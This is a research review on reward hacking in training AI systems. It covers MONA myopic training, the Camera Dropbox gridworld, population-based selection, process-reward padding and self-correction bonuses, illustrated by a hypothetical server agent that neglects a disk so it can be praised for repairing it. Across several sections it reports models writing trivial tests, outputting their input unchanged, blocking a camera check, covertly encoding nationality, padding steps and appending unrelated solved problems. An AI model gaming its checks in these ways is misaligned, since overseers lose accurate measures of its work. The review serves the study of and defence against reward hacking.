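Farquhar and colleagues also report that after 300 to 400 training steps, both kinds of model were writing better code, but the ordinary model's tests were already narrower. On a problem about capitalising the first and last letter of every word, it tested only single words and an empty string, while the MONA model also tested whole sentences. By about 500 steps the ordinary model was hacking openly. When asked to sort a list of numbers, the MONA model sorted it, but the ordinary model wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then a program that returned its input unchanged. The penalty for long code probably encouraged this, since returning the input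 takes fewer characters than sorting it.

The tie between 0.1 and 0.1 limits what we can conclude about MONA from this experiment. The models trained with MONA also sometimes tried trivial tests, and training did not reinforce those tests for the easy marks that followed. But the scores did not favour varied tests either, so the models presumably wrote them because they already tended to before training. A model that already tended to write trivial tests might well have continued to do so.

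Of the four forms of problem creation, this is closest to adding easy work, as the clerk with five forms does, except that the model makes the task easier rather than longer. It doesn't break anything that worked, report a false fault, or let a real one develop.

Other researchers who train one model as both programmer and tester have run into the same problem. Nunez (2026), in *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests*, calls it "permissiveness collapse". If the reward is the pass rate, trivial tests maximise it. Nunez changes the reward but not how credit is assigned. A test earns more the better its passes and failures match which programs are correct, so a test that every program passes earns nothing. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 5.8 percentage points more problems at the first attempt than the model it started from. *Code-A1* (2026) uses separate models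 to write the programs and the tests. In a comparison where one model does both, that model cannot see the program while it writes the tests.

Nunez's reward works only if the developer has an independent measure of correctness. Farquhar and colleagues meant their experiment to represent tasks where the developer must rely on the agent for part of the evaluation, as the engineer relies on the server agent's log.

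### Blocking the camera

Two steps are too few to show what happens as an agent looks further ahead, so Farquhar and colleagues also built Camera Dropbox, a puzzle on a 4 × 4 grid. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per move, for up to 50 moves. The designers wanted only one box in the hole, and the episode ends when a camera detects a box going in, so the agent normally earns the reward for one box. But if the agent first pushes a box in front of the camera, it can push both boxes into the hole and earn the reward twice. The reward for a second box would offset the penalty for 100 moves, and an episode lasts at most 50, so blocking the camera increases the agent's total reward whenever there is time to do it.

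The main version of this experiment calculated the agent's behaviour exactly instead of training a neural network. It varied the optimisation horizon, the number of steps whose rewards count towards an action's value. A horizon of 1 is MONA and a horizon of 50 is ordinary reinforcement learning. The approval came from a policy that was optimal under a corrected reward, which subtracts 1 for the second box.

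With accurate approval and a horizon of 1, the agent pushed one box into the hole and did not block the camera. As the horizon lengthened, it blocked the camera more often. Random noise in the approval made the most short-sighted agents worse at the task, and they needed a longer horizon to do it reliably. Even with a lot of noise, an agent with some intermediate horizon performed well without blocking the camera. With no approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to finish the task, but it was less prone to block the camera than an agent with very noisy approval.

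How far an agent can safely look ahead depends on how long the hack takes. In a version of the puzzle where blocking the camera took up to three boxes, longer horizons were safe. The server example is similar. Suppose a disk fills after three neglected steps, and the agent counts the rewards of three steps at γ = 0.9. If the disk starts clean, the repair lies beyond the agent's horizon, so the agent does maintenance, for a total reward of 2.71 instead of the 0 it would get from neglect.

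But suppose the agent skips one round of maintenance for some other reason. The repair is now within three steps, and neglecting the disk twice more before fixing the site earns 0.81 × 5 = 4.05. Farquhar and colleagues warn that an agent may complete the early part of a hack by accident and then need only a little foresight to finish it. With a horizon of 1, the lapse makes no difference, because maintenance still earns 1 and neglect still earns 0. A developer who wants a longer horizon has to guess the length of the shortest hack.

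The team also trained neural networks on the puzzle, with ten runs for each method. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the released data that the ordinary agent hacked 91.5% of the time and did the task as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%. Heath repeated the exact calculation on the grid but took the neural-network figures from the original team's files, so they are a check on the data and not a second experiment.

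To check whether MONA removes the incentive or only keeps the agent from trying the hack, Farquhar and colleagues started another set of runs from a network that already blocked the camera every time. MONA training removed the habit and taught the network to push in a single box, in about as many steps as training from scratch took. They show the best of three runs and say the others looked similar. This is good evidence that MONA does more than steer exploration, but they tested it only on the small grid. A language model that learned to neglect prevention during earlier training might be harder to correct.

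Camera Dropbox represents tampering with a check to repeat a rewarded action. The agent disables the safeguard that would have prevented the second box, which is needless work. The closest equivalent for the server agent would be switching off the duplicate check on incident tickets and then closing the same ticket twice. In the paper's remaining main experiment, a model assessing loan applications learned to covertly pass on an applicant's nationality in its summaries under ordinary training, but not under MONA. None of the three experiments includes an agent that causes damage in order to repair it, or that lets a fault develop because the repair will earn more. The theorem still covers those cases, because they also depend on a later reward reinforcing an earlier action.

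The researchers also describe an experiment that didn't work. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions and could have earned more by taking turns to win at very low prices. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, they tried several ways of coordinating, including using the opening bid to secretly signal how much an agent could pay. Their rewards rose each time, but they always drifted back to competing and did not learn to collude. Farquhar and colleagues blame the complicated training setup.

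### What MONA costs

An agent trained with MONA will almost always earn less measured reward than one given ordinary training, because MONA doesn't maximise total reward. In the coding experiment this helped, because the measure was poor. Where the measure is good, the developer gives up real performance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and later called it brilliant. A supervisor scoring it immediately would have given it a low score, so an agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned it.

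MONA also gives no protection against a single bad step that looks good. In the coding experiment, some models wrote programs that listed the expected answer to each test. This takes only one step, so the penalty for long code, rather than MONA, kept it in check.

The size of a step therefore matters. Farquhar and colleagues recommend that a step be no larger than the supervisor can evaluate accurately. If the engineer scores each command the server agent runs, adding a faulty setting and later removing it are separate steps. If she gives one score to a whole night's work, the agent can break the site and repair it within a single step, and she rewards both when she praises the recovery.

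Good approval is hard to supply in practice. In Camera Dropbox the researchers could compute it, because they knew exactly what they wanted. Heath instead used two simple classifiers, which predicted how likely a step was to belong to the intended behaviour and to the hack respectively, and took the difference as the approval. The best of these agents never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and mostly used a single random seed per setting. An agent that usually fails has little chance to hack, so this result is little evidence about whether learned approval is safe. The second classifier also has to learn to recognise the hack, whereas much of MONA's appeal is that the supervisor doesn't need to.

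### Whether developers need it yet

In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues wrote that current systems probably did not need MONA. They advised developers to improve monitoring first and fix hacks as they found them. They made an exception for developers who can't tolerate even rare hidden failures and don't trust their monitor to catch them all. Rohin Shah, the paper's senior author, said in the online discussion that there wasn't much serious reward hacking at the time, so MONA wasn't worth the loss of performance.

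That reason is weaker now, because hacks have become more varied and sophisticated as models have improved, and some have caused real-world incidents. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes these changes and proposes a different remedy, GRAFT. When a monitor detects a hack during training, GRAFT confines what the model learns from it to a separate set of parameters, which the developer deletes afterwards. In tests on small models, this also prevented hacks that the monitor had missed. Unlike MONA, GRAFT needs a monitor that catches some hacks, but it lets the model keep learning from long sequences of rewards.

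Google DeepMind seems to have moved towards other methods. Google DeepMind (2025) presented MONA as a way to keep an AI system's long-term planning understandable to people. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) described it as an alternative strategy their team had explored. Most of the team's effort on helping weak supervisors train strong systems was going into debate, in which AI systems argue against each other. They mention several safety tools that Google uses in production, but not MONA.

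*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) takes the opposite approach to MONA by estimating how much each step of a long task contributed to the final reward. Earlier steps can then get credit for later results, which MONA prevents. An outage would lower the reward of a server agent trained this way if the reward is uptime, but if the reward is the number of incidents resolved, the neglect that led to an incident can share the credit for resolving it.

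## How the incentive can return when steps are judged singly

Setting the discount factor γ to 0 prevents training from crediting neglect with the praise for a repair it later made necessary. But the incentive can return if the engineer scores the neglect highly, either because she counts the later praise or because she approves of the neglect itself. It can also return if a company keeps whichever agent has collected the most praise. And an agent trained on one step at a time may still plan many steps ahead.

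### Scoring a step after seeing what followed

Suppose the server agent emails a customer about a planned restart. With ordinary training, the engineer can score the email 0, wait for the customer's reply and score that, and the training program passes the credit back to the email. With myopic training, she has to judge the email without waiting for the reply. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher whom Farquhar and colleagues cite as a sceptic about myopic training, argued in 2020 that this is a serious handicap, because the supervisor has to understand in advance why each action is good.

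One compromise is to let the supervisor read the whole record before she scores the individual steps, while training still credits each step only with its own score. Ngo called this semi-myopia. He thought it would reduce performance less than full myopia would, but that it would also undo much of the safety benefit. If the supervisor has already seen a final state that wrongly impresses her, she will tend to approve of all the steps that led to it. Her scores then reinforce the same steps that ordinary training would have reinforced if she had given one large reward at the end, so she has done the credit assignment that myopic training was meant to remove.

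In the server example, suppose the engineer reads the log on Friday, and each step's score includes an added fraction k of the next step's score. Neglect followed by a repair then scores 0 + 5k, and maintenance followed by more maintenance scores 1 + k. Neglect scores higher whenever k is above 0.25. The discount factor in ordinary training has the same threshold, because it weights the next step's reward in the same way that k weights the next step's score.

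Hindsight can also help. If the engineer traces the outage back to the full disk, she can rate the neglect lower. But she may not, because a week with an outage and a quick recovery may look quite good to her.

Rohin Shah, later senior author on the MONA paper, accepted part of this. He agreed that forecasting is a burden for the supervisor, and that she shouldn't wait so long to score steps that a manipulative plan could play out first. But he thought myopic training was still worth having because it is safer when supervisors make mistakes. A small error in a reward function can make a disastrous plan the best one available, while a small error in approval is much less likely to do this, because the supervisor would have to approve of the disastrous steps themselves. His example was the boat that circled to hit the same blocks, since a person scoring its moves would not have approved of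 the circling.

Shah largely conceded that a person assigning rewards by hand might also have refused to reward the boat. He then claimed instead that people are better at judging actions than at assigning rewards. Ngo thought this was true mainly where people already know what the agent should do. If the agent is supposed to find strategies that nobody has thought of, the supervisor has to predict where each action leads and rate the predicted result, and she would do better to rate the actual result. Shah proposed making the supervisor more capable than the agent, for example with help from other AI systems. They eventually agreed that their main disagreement was whether people can judge an action without estimating its consequences.

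The boat is a favourable example for Shah because going in circles looks wrong to anyone watching. The server agent's steps all look reasonable, so approval protects the company only if the engineer thinks about their consequences, and Ngo expected that to be difficult.

Ngo also doubted that a supervisor could avoid the problem by refusing to look at outcomes. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay on whether short-sighted agents would be safe, adapts his example of an agent that plans a novel full of propaganda for AI. Reading the propaganda may persuade the supervisor to approve, but she can't judge the novel properly without reading it. In Ngo's version, the agent submits one paragraph at a time, and the supervisor comes across the propaganda in her own forecast of the later paragraphs. He conceded that her forecast might be too rough to reproduce the propaganda, but thought it would then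 usually be too rough to supervise difficult work. A rough forecast gives even less protection in the server example, where the incentive returns as long as the engineer expects the agent to handle an outage well and counts that in favour of the step she is scoring.

Farquhar and colleagues tested approval based on outcomes in their loan-application task. They had a separate, fixed model finish the task after the trained model's step, and used the result as the approval for that step. The trained model therefore could not gain by setting up rewards for its own later steps. The hack still returned, because the trained model learned to shape its step so that the fixed model reached a high-scoring result by means the rules forbade. This is direct evidence that myopic training alone doesn't remove a multi-step hack, although it comes from one fairly artificial task.

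They also list six ways to produce approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety. The right-hand column applies each to the server agent.

| How the engineer scores a step | How a later rescue could raise the score for neglect |
|---|---|
| Predicts how she would finish the job herself | She would let the disk fill too |
| Predicts how useful the step will be if the agent carries on, without watching it do so | She expects a rescue and counts it as a success |
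| Asks a better forecaster, such as a prediction market | Traders foresee a well-scored rescue and don't mention the cause |
| Finishes the job herself in a simulator | She performs the rescue and credits the earlier step |
| Has the agent finish the job in a simulator | The agent's simulated rescue counts |
| Waits for the real result and passes the reward back | The rescue counts as it does in ordinary training |

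Farquhar and colleagues used the second method in their main experiments and expect it to be the right choice in many cases. They have not tested the whole ranking in a realistic setting.

Moving up the table has a drawback. Kaiqu Liang and colleagues proposed in 2025 that supervisors see simulated outcomes before they score an AI system's answers, because an answer that flatters the user can look good until its results are known. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to keep outcomes out of the approval and address flattery in other ways. Looking ahead in a simulator makes a supervisor harder to fool with a single step but easier to fool with a sequence of steps.

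### Approving the neglect itself

On Tuesday the disk is 80% full, and the agent answers a waiting customer instead of cleaning it. The engineer, who doesn't know what will happen later in the week, scores this 1.2 and would have scored cleaning the disk 1. If this happens every day, myopic training will teach the agent to answer customers and let the disk fill. The score for the later repair doesn't affect what the agent learns here, so the agent has no incentive to cause an outage. The outage still happens, and the company then praises the agent for fixing it. MONA can't prevent this because the error is in the score for a single step.

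The engineer may make this mistake because putting the customer first looks like sensible prioritising. She may also value a rescue more than the work that would have made it unnecessary. Elections provide some evidence on the second possibility. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) matched federal disaster spending in US counties with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. It compared each county with itself over time and adjusted for national swings.

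When relief spending in a county rose, the president's party gained votes there. An increase from $1 to $10 per person raised the party's vote share by about 0.77 percentage points, and each additional vote took about $27,000 of relief on average. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control and emergency planning, had no detectable effect on the vote. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within a single election cycle and about $15 in the long run. The federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. The $15 is an average over past projects, and the next project would probably save less per dollar because governments tend to do the most urgent work first.

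Voters didn't reward preparedness projects even when they began and ended within one presidential term, which suggests that the problem isn't just that the benefits come too late for voters to notice. The largest projects earned no votes either. Voters did reward relief paid directly to individuals, such as compensation for lost crops, but not relief spent on shared needs such as clearing debris. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, so the study can't show whether voters would have rewarded prevention that paid them directly. Some of the apparent preference for relief over prevention may therefore be a preference for direct payments, which the engineer doesn't get from the server agent.

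Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the idea that voters don't value prevention. In national surveys, a large majority supported more spending on it, preferred it to relief, and rewarded hypothetical candidates more for it. Many respondents brought up prevention before the interviewers mentioned it. Ballot measures to fund prevention also passed as often as other measures. Gilens and colleagues point out that Healy and Malhotra measured election results, not preferences. Voters may want prevention but hear much less about it than about relief, which follows an event already in the news.

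Step approval resembles the surveys more than the elections in that the engineer sees the maintenance step and has to score it. If people undervalue prevention mainly because they don't hear about it, asking them to rate each step should correct much of the problem. But the survey respondents knew they were choosing between prevention and relief. The engineer sees a disk to clean and a customer to answer, and she can't tell from the log that cleaning the disk would prevent an outage.

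Managers are a closer comparison, since they watch the work and decide whom to praise. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) uses a simulation model and more than a dozen case studies of improvement programmes at companies in the car, electronics, oil and other industries. It describes a "capability trap", in which workers under pressure to produce more can skip maintenance and training. Output rises immediately because they spend the time producing, and the machines don't deteriorate until later. When output falls again, managers respond with more pressure, which leaves even less time for maintenance.

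The managers also draw the wrong lesson. In one of the paper's illustrations, a team needs six more productive hours per person each week. Workers find two by cutting breaks and four by cutting maintenance, training and other improvement work. The manager sees only that output rose by six hours' worth after she applied pressure, so she overestimates the effect of pressure on effort by up to a factor of three. When the equipment later fails, she is more likely to blame the workers than her own decision months earlier.

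In this case, neglecting maintenance earns immediate approval because it improves the visible numbers. An agent trained on those numbers with γ = 0 would learn to skip maintenance even if nobody praised it for repairs.

Repenning and Sterman also found that companies stuck in this trap promoted people who rescued failing projects. One project leader told them that the culture rewarded heroes and "that's how I got where I've gotten". The senior managers then tended to be former heroes, who favoured people like themselves. This evidence comes from interviews and a model, so it doesn't show how often people are promoted for rescuing projects compared with preventing problems. Repenning and Sterman also don't suggest that the heroes wanted the crises. A company can promote people who neglect prevention without anyone deciding to reward that neglect.

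### Selecting agents by their results

Developers also select among agents. Suppose a company runs twenty server agents, trains each one myopically, and periodically replaces the four lowest-scoring agents with copies of the four highest-scoring. An agent that neglects its disk and then repairs the site averages 2.5 points per step, while a careful agent averages 1. Myopic training gives the neglect no credit for the later repair, but the higher average makes the company more likely to copy the neglectful agent, and the copies inherit its habit of neglect.

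Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied this effect in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a learning system causes in the inputs it will face later. For example, a program that recommends news articles can become more accurate by predicting readers' choices better or by making the readers more predictable. They call an incentive hidden if the learner behaves as though it did not exist. In the server example, myopic training hides the incentive to let the disk fill, but the agent would still gain from doing so.

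In one test of whether selection would reveal such an incentive, an agent repeatedly chose to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowered its immediate reward by half a point and raised its next reward by one point. An agent that always defected earned −0.5 per step, and one that always cooperated earned 0. Defecting still gave the higher reward at any single step, so an agent trained with γ = 0 was supposed to defect. Neglecting the disk is like cooperating in this test, since it loses the agent a point now and makes a larger score available on the next step.

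Agents trained by a standard method, without selection, learned to defect. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. In large populations, the learners often cooperated, although each was still training on immediate reward alone. Cooperation was more common with larger populations and more frequent selection. A large population is more likely to contain an agent that cooperates by chance, and selection then copies that agent. In a second test, programs had to predict two random numbers. A bad guess about one number made the other easier to predict next time, and with selection the programs learned to make the bad guess.

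The effect appeared even when selection took place after every step, so that learners were compared on one reward at a time. The likely reason is that an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so it is already in the better position when the comparison is made. Similarly, if the company judges its server agents by their scores on a single day, neglectful agents with a recent outage to repair will be near the top.

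Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates how much each action is worth, failed the first test without any selection. With its discount factor, γ, set to 0, it still cooperated 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs. The agent couldn't see which position it was in. Because it usually repeated its last action, it mostly cooperated just after it had cooperated, when rewards were higher, and it attributed those higher rewards to the action instead of the position. Setting γ to 0 in the code therefore doesn't always produce short-sighted behaviour. A server agent that can see whether the site is up should be less prone to this mistake.

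Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Readers became more interested in the topics it showed them, and those who disliked its choices came back less often. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only when the recommender was more than 60% accurate, so weaker learners apparently couldn't exploit the incentive. The researchers built these effects into the simulation, so it doesn't show how large they would be on a real news site.

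Their proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so an agent that cooperates passes the benefit to a competitor. For the server agents, this would mean rotating them so that the one that neglects a disk isn't the one praised for the repair. Swapping brought the behaviour close to its normal level in both simple tests, though ten learners with selection after every step still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It did not work well in the news simulation. Rotation also wouldn't help a company that compares whole teams of identical agents, because the praise would stay within the team.

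MONA's theorem doesn't cover this kind of selection, because it concerns only the score that training gives each action. A reader commenting on *Open Problems with Myopia* makes a similar distinction between standard methods for training language models, which reinforce individual actions and should favour the short-sighted choice, and selection among whole policies, which could favour cooperation across time. How much this matters depends on how often developers select and from how many candidates. Picking the best of three finished models applies far less selection pressure than population-based training does, but customers add to that pressure if they keep buying the agent with the most impressive record of repairs.

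### Short-sighted training and long-sighted reasoning

An agent trained myopically can still reason beyond the next step. To predict that the engineer will approve of cleaning the disk, the agent has to work out what a full disk would do next week. Good approval therefore teaches an agent to think about the future, which is what Farquhar and colleagues want. They compare this to language models, which can write coherent paragraphs even though they learn by predicting one short piece of text at a time.

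Suppose one agent always picks the step the engineer will rate highest now, while another has come to want her approval in general. The two may behave identically during training, but once deployed, the second might let the disk fill up because it expects a lot of praise for fixing the problem.

Training pushes against this, since the second agent would lose points each time it neglected the disk. But training can only correct behaviour that occurs, so the correction never happens if the agent neglects the disk only when it believes its scores no longer affect training.

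It is unclear why training would produce the second agent, since the scores don't favour it over the first. *Open Problems with Myopia* considers a related possibility, an agent whose goal is to do well in training, and concludes that it probably won't matter in practice. Such a goal seems more complicated than most training objectives, and small improvements in performance are unlikely to lead to it. This is more reassuring for a model with no prior training than for a language model already trained on a great deal of text about people who plan ahead to win praise. Farquhar and colleagues, citing Ngo, write that a character instilled by developers could also lead a model to hack.

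The same essay describes stranger cases, in which an agent reasons about the future although it cares only about the present. In one, pressing a button gives the agent 1 point in this episode and takes 10 points from the next. An agent that cares only about this episode should press it. But if the agent thinks its predecessors reasoned exactly as it does, it expects to end up with −9 if it presses, because they would have pressed too, and 0 if it doesn't. It may therefore refrain, which benefits the next episode.

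In another version, the 10-point loss falls on every step after the thousandth. An agent that doesn't know which step it is on has a purely selfish reason to refrain if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it has passed the thousandth. These arguments depend on the agent being uncertain about its own position, and a server agent that can see its disk and the date is less uncertain. It may still not know whether it is in training, which is the essay's main concern.

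Ngo also thought that myopic training achieves little here because an elaborate plan, such as breaking into the training program to change the scores, is too complicated for an agent to find by chance. An agent that carries out such a plan must already have wanted to, whatever training gave it credit for. This argument is reasonable for break-ins, but it doesn't apply well to neglect, which ordinary training can turn into a habit without any plan.

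The recent experiments do little to settle whether myopically trained models plan for later approval. Farquhar and colleagues' language-model tasks had only two steps, and an agent that secretly planned this way might have passed them too. The study of OpenAI's o3 that Rogero described shows that a model can pursue a score quite generally, but it did not test whether the model would accept a lower score now to get a higher one later.

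A more direct test would be to train a server agent myopically and then convince it that its scores no longer affect training. If it still cleaned the disk, even though neglecting the disk would let it make a highly praised repair the next day, that would be some evidence of short-sighted reasoning. But the agent might clean the disk only because it suspected a test.

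## What language models have done when rewarded for steps and corrections

Several teams have trained language models with rewards for individual steps and described what went wrong. In most of the failures, the models padded, split or repeated their work, which earned more reward. Research on self-correction is closer to the server agent's loop, because researchers reward a model for improving on its own failed attempt.

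### Padding the work

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models on math problems. Their process reward model learned from step labels that Lightman and colleagues had collected. When the reward was the sum of the step scores, the models learned to write "thinking" steps, which discuss how to approach a problem, without going on to solve it.

One of their examples shows why. A model took nine steps to answer a question about rotating a complex number. The first three steps were thinking, and the reward model scored them 0.97, 0.75 and 0.99. In the other six, the model attempted a solution and made several mistakes, and the scores for those steps added up to −0.17. The whole answer earned 2.54, but the model would have earned 2.71 by stopping after the thinking. Training made the three thinking steps more likely and all six solution steps less likely, including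 two that had scored 0.90 and 0.70.

Cheng and colleagues' alternative, min-form credit assignment, values an answer by its worst step. If the lowest of the n step scores belongs to step w, the credit for step t is

G_t = min(r_t, …, r_n) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w

In the example, the seventh step has the lowest score, −0.70, so the first seven steps each get −0.70 and the last two get zero. Padding the answer with extra steps can't raise the lowest score, so it doesn't increase the reward. In practice the team approximated the minimum with a weighted sum that strongly favors low scores, which let them leave the rest of the training program unchanged.

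With summed scores, training collapsed after 25 updates. By the 80th update, average accuracy on five math benchmarks had dropped from 39.5% before training to about 30%. With the min-form rule, the same model reached 49.3%, close to the 48.3% reached by a model trained on correct final answers.

For the server agent, this rule would score neglect followed by repair at 0 and two rounds of maintenance at 1, however highly the engineer rates the repair. But once the agent has neglected the disk, a good repair can't raise the lowest score, so training gives the agent little reason to do the repair well unless a bad one would score even lower than the neglect. This drawback matters less in mathematics, where one wrong step usually spoils the answer.

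The rule also doesn't require a model to attempt anything. Models trained on step scores alone eventually found a new hack in every run, after about 270 updates in the one Cheng and colleagues plot. They answered math problems with "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or with nothing at all. The reward model reads an answer from left to right, so it gave these harmless openings high scores even though no solution followed. Adding a reward for correct final answers on a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised average accuracy to 53.3%.

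Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, tried rewarding the proportion of correct steps instead of their sum. If the reward model judged k of n steps correct, the answer earned

0.4 × k/n + 0.6 × y

where y is 1 if the reward model accepted the answer as a whole and 0 if it didn't. An answer with two wrong steps out of ten earns 0.32 for its steps. If the model splits the eight correct steps into 18, it makes the same two mistakes but earns 0.36. The models did learn to split steps, which Rahman and colleagues call step inflation. One problem took 19 steps early in training and 39 steps 190 updates later, with simple additions spread over several steps. Of the four scoring rules the team compared, this one produced the least accurate models.

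Another of their rules divided each step's reward by the number of steps, and models put the whole solution into a single step. Cheng and colleagues saw the same thing when they subtracted the average step score of other answers to the same problem, which penalised answers with more steps. Models can exploit both rules because they decide where one step ends and the next begins. A server agent that writes its own log can also choose how to divide its work into steps.

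Similar padding appeared in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which trained judge models to compare two answers, criticise them and pick the better one. Part of the reward depended on how well a judge's criticisms matched a human's. The team first measured the share of the human's criticisms that the judge covered. The judge learned to write far too many, because an extra criticism could raise that share but never lower it. The team then switched to a measure that also penalised unmatched criticisms. In long runs, the judge began to repeat identical criticisms, and its reward for criticism rose while it became worse at picking the better answer. A judge's criticisms are reports of faults, so this is fairly close to raising false alarms.

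The same split between measured behaviour and results appeared in a search agent that Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained to answer questions. The reward was a weighted sum that added points for correct answers and for answers supported by retrieved text, and subtracted points for too many searches, repeated queries and malformed commands. After 500 updates, the agent answered 26.8% of test questions exactly right. After 1,000, its training score had risen to about 0.50, but its accuracy had fallen to 19.9%. About 88% of its answers were still supported by retrieved text, so they looked carefully researched. Verma describes the agent as searching a lot, but the paper's figures show only about one query per question, so it probably wasn't searching needlessly.

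Verma's remedy was to make the points for good behaviour depend on being right. If f is the correctness of the answer, from 0 to 1, the reward becomes

f + f·σ(f) × (behaviour points)

where σ is the logistic function, a smooth curve that equals 0.5 at f = 0 and 0.73 at f = 1. A wrong answer now earns nothing for looking careful, while a fully correct one earns 73% of its behaviour points. Wang and colleagues used a simpler version, which rewarded criticisms only when the judge had picked the right answer. Without this condition, their judge's average benchmark score fell from 0.648 to 0.628.

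For the server agent, this would mean counting approval of a repair only to the extent that the website stayed up. The engineer would then need the same outcome measure that step approval was supposed to replace. Verma points out that the condition also gives little guidance to an agent that rarely succeeds.

Rewarding results alone did not prevent needless work either. When Verma removed all the behaviour points and rewarded only correctness, the agent made excessive tool calls and its training collapsed.

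### Solving a problem nobody asked about

Rahman and colleagues also describe runs in which a reward model read the whole response and judged whether the answer was correct. The models being trained learned to attempt the assigned problem and then append an unrelated problem that they could already solve. The reward model judged the appended problem instead and gave full marks. Accuracy on the test problems fell to nearly zero.

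This case comes closest in this section to creating a problem in order to solve it. It is an example of needless or easy work, like the easy tests that models wrote for themselves in Farquhar and colleagues' experiment. The appended problem did no damage, but the assigned one remained unsolved. The equivalent for the server agent would be to end a report on an incident it had failed to fix with an account of a routine fault it had once repaired, and get credit for that repair.

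The reward came from a single verdict on the whole response, so step scoring did not cause this hack. The hack also worked against a reward model that judged only final answers, although it took about 400 updates, compared with 50 to 100 for the two reward models that checked each step. MONA probably wouldn't have prevented it if each response counted as a single step.

Rahman and colleagues stopped it by rewarding a response only if it contained exactly one answer with no text after it. With this check, a model trained with their best reward model averaged 47.4% accuracy on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for one trained on known correct answers. The check works because a math problem should have only one answer. An engineer can't set a similar limit on incidents, since she doesn't know how many a server will have.

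### Rewarding a second attempt for beating the first

Rewarding a model directly for correcting its own mistakes also rewards it for having a mistake to correct. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) used a reward of this kind in SCoRe, the method they describe in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. In SCoRe, a model answers a problem, reads a message saying its solution might contain an error, and then answers again. It sees this message whether or not its first answer was right.

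Ordinary reinforcement learning on both attempts did not teach the models to correct themselves. They learned to give their best answer first and then leave it mostly unchanged, which scored just as well on the training problems. To make correction more attractive, Kumar and colleagues added a bonus to the second attempt. Let r₁ and r₂ be 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one. The second attempt then earns

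r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

where α sets the size of the bonus. Fixing a wrong answer earns an extra α, spoiling a right answer loses α, and any other pair of attempts leaves the reward unchanged.

The effect on the first attempt depends on the discount factor. If training passes the second attempt's reward back to the first, the credit for the first attempt is

r₁ + γ[r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)] = (1 − γα)r₁ + γ(1 + α)r₂

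When γα is greater than 1, the coefficient of r₁ is negative, so a correct first answer lowers the total. A model that can give the right answer on the second attempt then earns more by first giving a wrong one. The same condition applies to the server agent, where α is the extra reward for a repair and 1 is the score the agent gives up by skipping maintenance.

Kumar and colleagues set α to 10 for both mathematics and programming. With a bonus that large, any discount factor above 0.1 would have made failing first worthwhile. But they used myopic training (γ = 0) in all their main experiments.

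| Credit for the first attempt | γ = 0, α = 10 (main experiments) | γ = 0.8, α = 1 (one extra test) | γ = 0.8, α = 10 (not tried) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, then right | 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Wrong, then right | 0 | 1.6 | 8.8 |
| Right, then wrong | 1 | 0.2 | −7 |
| Wrong, then wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

They ran the extra test to see whether a longer horizon would also encourage self-correction. It didn't, and the model again learned not to change its first answer. Because γα was only 0.8, being right twice still earned more reward than failing first and then correcting the answer, so the result is no evidence that models would avoid failing first if it earned more. At γ = 0.8, that would require α to exceed 1.25.

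In the untried setting, even a model that was poor at correcting itself would earn more reward on average by failing first than by answering correctly twice, as long as its second attempt succeeded more than about 20% of the time (1.8 ÷ 8.8). The behaviour would also be easy to discover in training, since the models already got about half of their first answers wrong.

The accuracy figures fit the absence of an incentive.

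| Model and test | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash on mathematics, before training | 52.6% | 41.4% |
| After SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% |
| After SCoRe without the bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro on programming, before training | 53.7% | 56.7% |
| After SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% |

In mathematics, first-attempt accuracy rose by 7.4 points and was the same with and without the bonus. The comparison with and without the bonus is the most useful one, because a bonus that taught the model to fail first should have lowered first-attempt accuracy. In programming, first attempts got slightly worse while second attempts got much better, which is also what deliberate early failure would produce. But the drop amounts to only two of the test's 164 problems, and at γ = 0 training gave the model no credit for failing.

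The change in accuracy on the second attempt also combines two effects, correcting wrong answers and spoiling correct ones. Before training, the math model's accuracy fell by 11.2 points when it was asked to check its work, and after training it rose by 4.4 points. Of this 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from spoiling fewer correct answers and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong ones. In programming, most of the improvement came from correcting more wrong answers.

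Kumar and colleagues kept the version of each model with the highest training reward. If that reward included the bonus, this choice would have favoured versions that made more mistakes and then fixed them, even at γ = 0. First-attempt accuracy in mathematics did not change, which suggests that any such effect was small.

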